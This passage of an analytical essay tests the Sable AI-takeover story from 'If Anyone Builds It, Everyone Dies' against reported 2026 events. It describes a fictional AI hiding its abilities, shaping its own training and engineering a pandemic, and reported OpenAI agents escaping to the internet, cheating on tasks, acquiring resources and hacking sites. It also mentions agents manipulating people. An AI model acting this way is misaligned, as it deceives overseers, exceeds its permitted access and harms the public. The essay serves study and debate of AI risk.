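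| It reasons in vectors | It reasons in tokens, the words and pieces of words that chatbots use | Galvanic could read its reasoning, so an unnoticed escape is harder to explain |
| It influences its later training through its math answers | It adjusts its own weights | It still changes itself, which Collier considers new |

The filmmakers also reduce the number of thoughts Sable has, and drop the new way of thinking that defeats the alarms and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Sable withholds. Without the proof, the film lacks the clearest sign of how badly Galvanic underrates its AI. The filmmakers wanted to show that "more capable versions of the technology we already have" might be dangerous enough.

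The film therefore avoids Greenblatt's objection to parallel scaling and softens his complaint about Galvanic's ignorance. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the film's companion page, argues that sudden progress is realistic and cites OpenAI's o1 as a single run that produced huge progress. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which is the advance Raemon compares parallel scaling to. The example supports Raemon's claim that progress comes in uneven steps. But OpenAI knew about the improvement and announced it, so the example doesn't show that a company could make such a step without noticing.

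The changes on the filmmakers' list don't give Galvanic a serious testing program or a rival with an equally good AI, and they don't show a world that earlier AIs have already transformed. Replacing one technique with another wouldn't fix these gaps, because they come from the decision to write about a single AI in a world much like the present. That decision also keeps the story short enough for three chapters or a 40-minute film.

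## What the events of 2026 show about the story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with Duncan Sabien, came out on September 16, 2026, a year to the day after the book. It reviews the year's events before considering how the book has aged. In 2025, AI agents learned to do hours of a programmer's work on their own. By March 2026, Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos, and in April it announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Over the summer, agents inside OpenAI broke loose.

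The Mythos episode is evidence both for and against the story. A model's abilities can evidently surprise the company that trained it, as Sable's would have surprised Galvanic. But Anthropic noticed and told the public within weeks, while Galvanic sells Sable to customers without ever finding out. The retrospective was also published two months before the 2026 event that most resembles a scene in the book, so it doesn't cover that event.

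### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the book, Sable could prove it but keeps quiet. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. No one steers Sable in this way during its sixteen hours.

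The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. So far nobody can follow it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A computer can still check the proof because the rules of proof are exact. Galvanic's staff can't read Sable's thoughts either, but they are worse off because nobody has a program that checks an AI's intentions in the same way.

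Yudkowsky reacted within hours. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also describes the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

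Some evidence supports this second view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability. Greenblatt had reasoned that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be useful for all kinds of things, unless it was much better at mathematics than at anything else, and he didn't think the story presented Sable that way. The AIs of 2026 look more like his exception. Sable is excellent at mathematics, hacking, swindling and biology, but a proof is evidence only of its ability in mathematics.

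The proof may not have required more than human ability. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without help from AI. Mathematicians are still working through it.

The proof does support the book on one point, though. Greenblatt thought that Galvanic could hardly underrate Sable so badly unless ability had jumped. Williams gives the dates at which real AIs covered much of the distance between Galvanic's estimate and Sable's actual ability. In May 2026, OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September it solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once. Alpöge's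 announcement came exactly six months after the one in May. A company whose view of its own model was a little more than half a year out of date could therefore make roughly Galvanic's mistake, even if ability had not jumped.

No company is known to have made it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their results, so each result gave people warning of the next. Even so, the last step surprised people who had seen the earlier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year.

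The reaction to Alpöge's announcement suggests that Sable was right to expect a proof to attract attention. A published proof is weaker evidence about whether a real AI would hide the ability to produce one, because a model that had successfully hidden this ability would look just like a model that lacked it.

### Rivals and the size of a jump

Greenblatt also objected that Sable has no equal in its world. The leading real models are close in ability. Hong reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models, including new Chinese ones, on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing poorly at software engineering, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had improved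 impressively.

Close rivals make it harder for one AI to get far ahead unnoticed, but they offer less protection if they all fail in the same way. The authors' retrospective mentions that Anthropic had an incident similar to OpenAI's, except that its agents manipulated people instead of hacking companies.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* allows a rough test of whether progress has jumped. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, into a single scale. The organization's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the new record was worth

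(174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years

of progress, or a little over four months. Epoch noted that this beat the earlier trend. But it is a small step next to what most people mean by a discontinuity. If a new technique delivered three years of progress overnight, the index would rise by about 42 points.

Even the five points are less exact than they look. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below Epoch's later figure. Averaging also obscures differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model could get much better at persuasion or hacking with little change in its average.

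The index would have been of little use to Galvanic, because it measures the ability that models show in tests. Sable would have earned a respectable score while hiding the rest of its ability. The index also doesn't show which score makes an AI dangerous. A score that rises steadily by a point a month might pass that level with no visible change in the graph, much as the temperature passed the point at which *Challenger*'s seals failed.

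The past year has shown much more clearly how fast AI is progressing. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes that her January forecast of how long a software task AIs could manage already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites an estimate by Greenblatt of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *AI 2027* has the speedup reach that level in about March 2027, so in November 2026 the real world was about four months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt once put the pace of *AI 2027* among the fastest 20 percent of the futures he expected. Progress has been even faster on this measure, but nothing like Sable's single night has happened.

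This is also bad news for the more hopeful critics. Shlegeris expected people to have spent years with powerful AIs before anyone could build a superintelligence. Jurkovic thinks that without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence may well arrive around early 2028. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Shlegeris now sees perhaps a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI will disrupt ordinary life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage. Gradual progress gives people more opportunities to learn from weaker AIs, but these help less if they come a few weeks apart.

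### The agents that got out of OpenAI

The middle of the Sable story, in which copies of an AI work together without their makers' knowledge, now also has a real counterpart. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally got onto the internet. In July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The authors' retrospective describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

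People were slow to grasp how much had happened. OpenAI gave its first public account at the end of July, but according to the retrospective, it became clear only in August that matters were much worse than the company had implied. More came out in September. *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) reports that independent researchers had traced hundreds of malicious software packages, uploaded to a public registry in May, to OpenAI's testing agents. The company had not disclosed this. Two weeks later, news broke that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June without authorization (Linford, *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges*).

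The incident ended very differently from the Sable story. People found the agents and stopped them, and outsiders could piece together what the agents had done from the traces they left. Nobody in the story follows any trace of Sable in time. The agents were apparently clumsier than Sable, so the incident belongs with the failures by AIs too weak to win, which Collier and Christiano think people can learn from.

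How much people learned, and how soon, is less encouraging. Marcus quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who says that OpenAI's staff found signs of the agents after a server crashed on July 4, and then wiped the server. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts three groups of agents over three months, each of which arose after the previous one had ended. The argument for gradual progress assumes that engineers who notice a problem understand it well enough to fix it, but OpenAI's staff noticed this one before they understood it. The public report of May's malicious packages came four months later, long enough for the best models to improve by almost five points on Epoch's trend. Jurkovic doubts that the incident was bad enough to move the American government, and he would try to persuade it to pause AI development only after an event about ten times as severe.

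The incident also bears on the complaint that the authors rigged the story in Sable's favor. They had expected the most reckless real companies to do much worse than Galvanic. Kubin considers OpenAI's failures elementary and can't believe its IT team was that bad. If Kubin is right, real agents needed less ingenuity to get out than Sable did. Some of the book's cleverest twists were then unnecessary, which was more or less Alexander's criticism.

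### Objections to describing the agents in human terms

Many people know the incident from Patel's account, in which the three groups are "secret AI civilizations" whose members grow excited, die and sacrifice themselves for one another. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this account dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses his objections in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth says that agents don't experience anything and cannot die, because they were never alive. In his view, they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things, but he worries that describing them in human terms draws attention away from OpenAI's lax precautions, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

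The same objection applies to the authors' retrospective and to the Sable story. The retrospective repeats Patel's word "civilizations", though in quotation marks, and describes the agents investigating "their own mortality". The Sable story describes an AI's wishes and worries from the AI's point of view.

The abstract argument is less vulnerable, because it requires goals only in the sense that a chess program such as Stockfish has the goal of winning. Stockfish is not alive and feels nothing, but if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Water behind a dam just collects until it spills over, and does nothing to get the dam removed. Investigators can study whether OpenAI's agents behaved more like Stockfish or more like water by examining what the agents did when something blocked them, without deciding whether they felt anything.

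Seth's point about motives is harder to dismiss. Training that rewards high scores is known to produce cheating on tasks. If the agents broke out mainly to cheat, better tests and stricter containment might prevent most such behavior. Sable, by contrast, has goals unrelated to its math problems and shapes its own training to protect them. The escape alone doesn't show whether an agent that cheats is an early version of Sable or has a much simpler fault.

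### The pandemic and the physical takeover

The agents acted only on computers in 2026. No event that year tested whether an AI could cause a pandemic or take over the physical world, as Sable does.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks such stories fail at these later steps. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh 2026), he grants that machines may eventually surpass the best people at nearly everything. He complains that writers spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI could become superintelligent and misaligned, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. They treat the physical world as if an AI could hack it like a computer. But hauling the material for a machine civilization across the globe takes a long time, however intelligent the AI is, and preparations for a worldwide attack are hard to hide.

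He also rejects the chess comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. A chess player sees the whole board and knows every rule, so the stronger player can count on winning. An AI in the physical world would have to learn many of the rules by experiment, and it would need months to test any effect that takes months to appear.

Kaveh criticizes *AI 2027*, and his argument applies only partly to Sable. In the *AI 2027* ending that Wennerberg quotes, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and triggers them all with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Kaveh considers this kind of synchronized operation impossible to prepare in secret. Sable's plan is more practical in this respect because it needs much less coordination. The outbreak looks like one researcher's mistake, infected people spread it themselves,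 and human workers keep the power plants and factories running for years afterward. Sable doesn't have to duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, because their owners gradually hand them over.

The last chapter, which the authors mean most seriously, is more open to criticism. Their story solves the problem of hauling material with a factory so small that it can copy itself from whatever lies around it. Bacteria already do this, so the idea breaks no law of physics, but nobody has built a machine that does it and also makes power plants. How fast such machines could cover the planet would depend on how long each generation took to build the next. Starting from one kilogram, forty doublings produce about a billion tons. That would take less than six weeks if each doubling took a day, but forty years if mining, energy and waste heat stretched each doubling to a year, which would give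 any surviving humans much more time to notice. Kaveh's bottlenecks are reasons to expect the slower figure, but none of the AIs of 2026 built anything that could be used to measure the doubling time.
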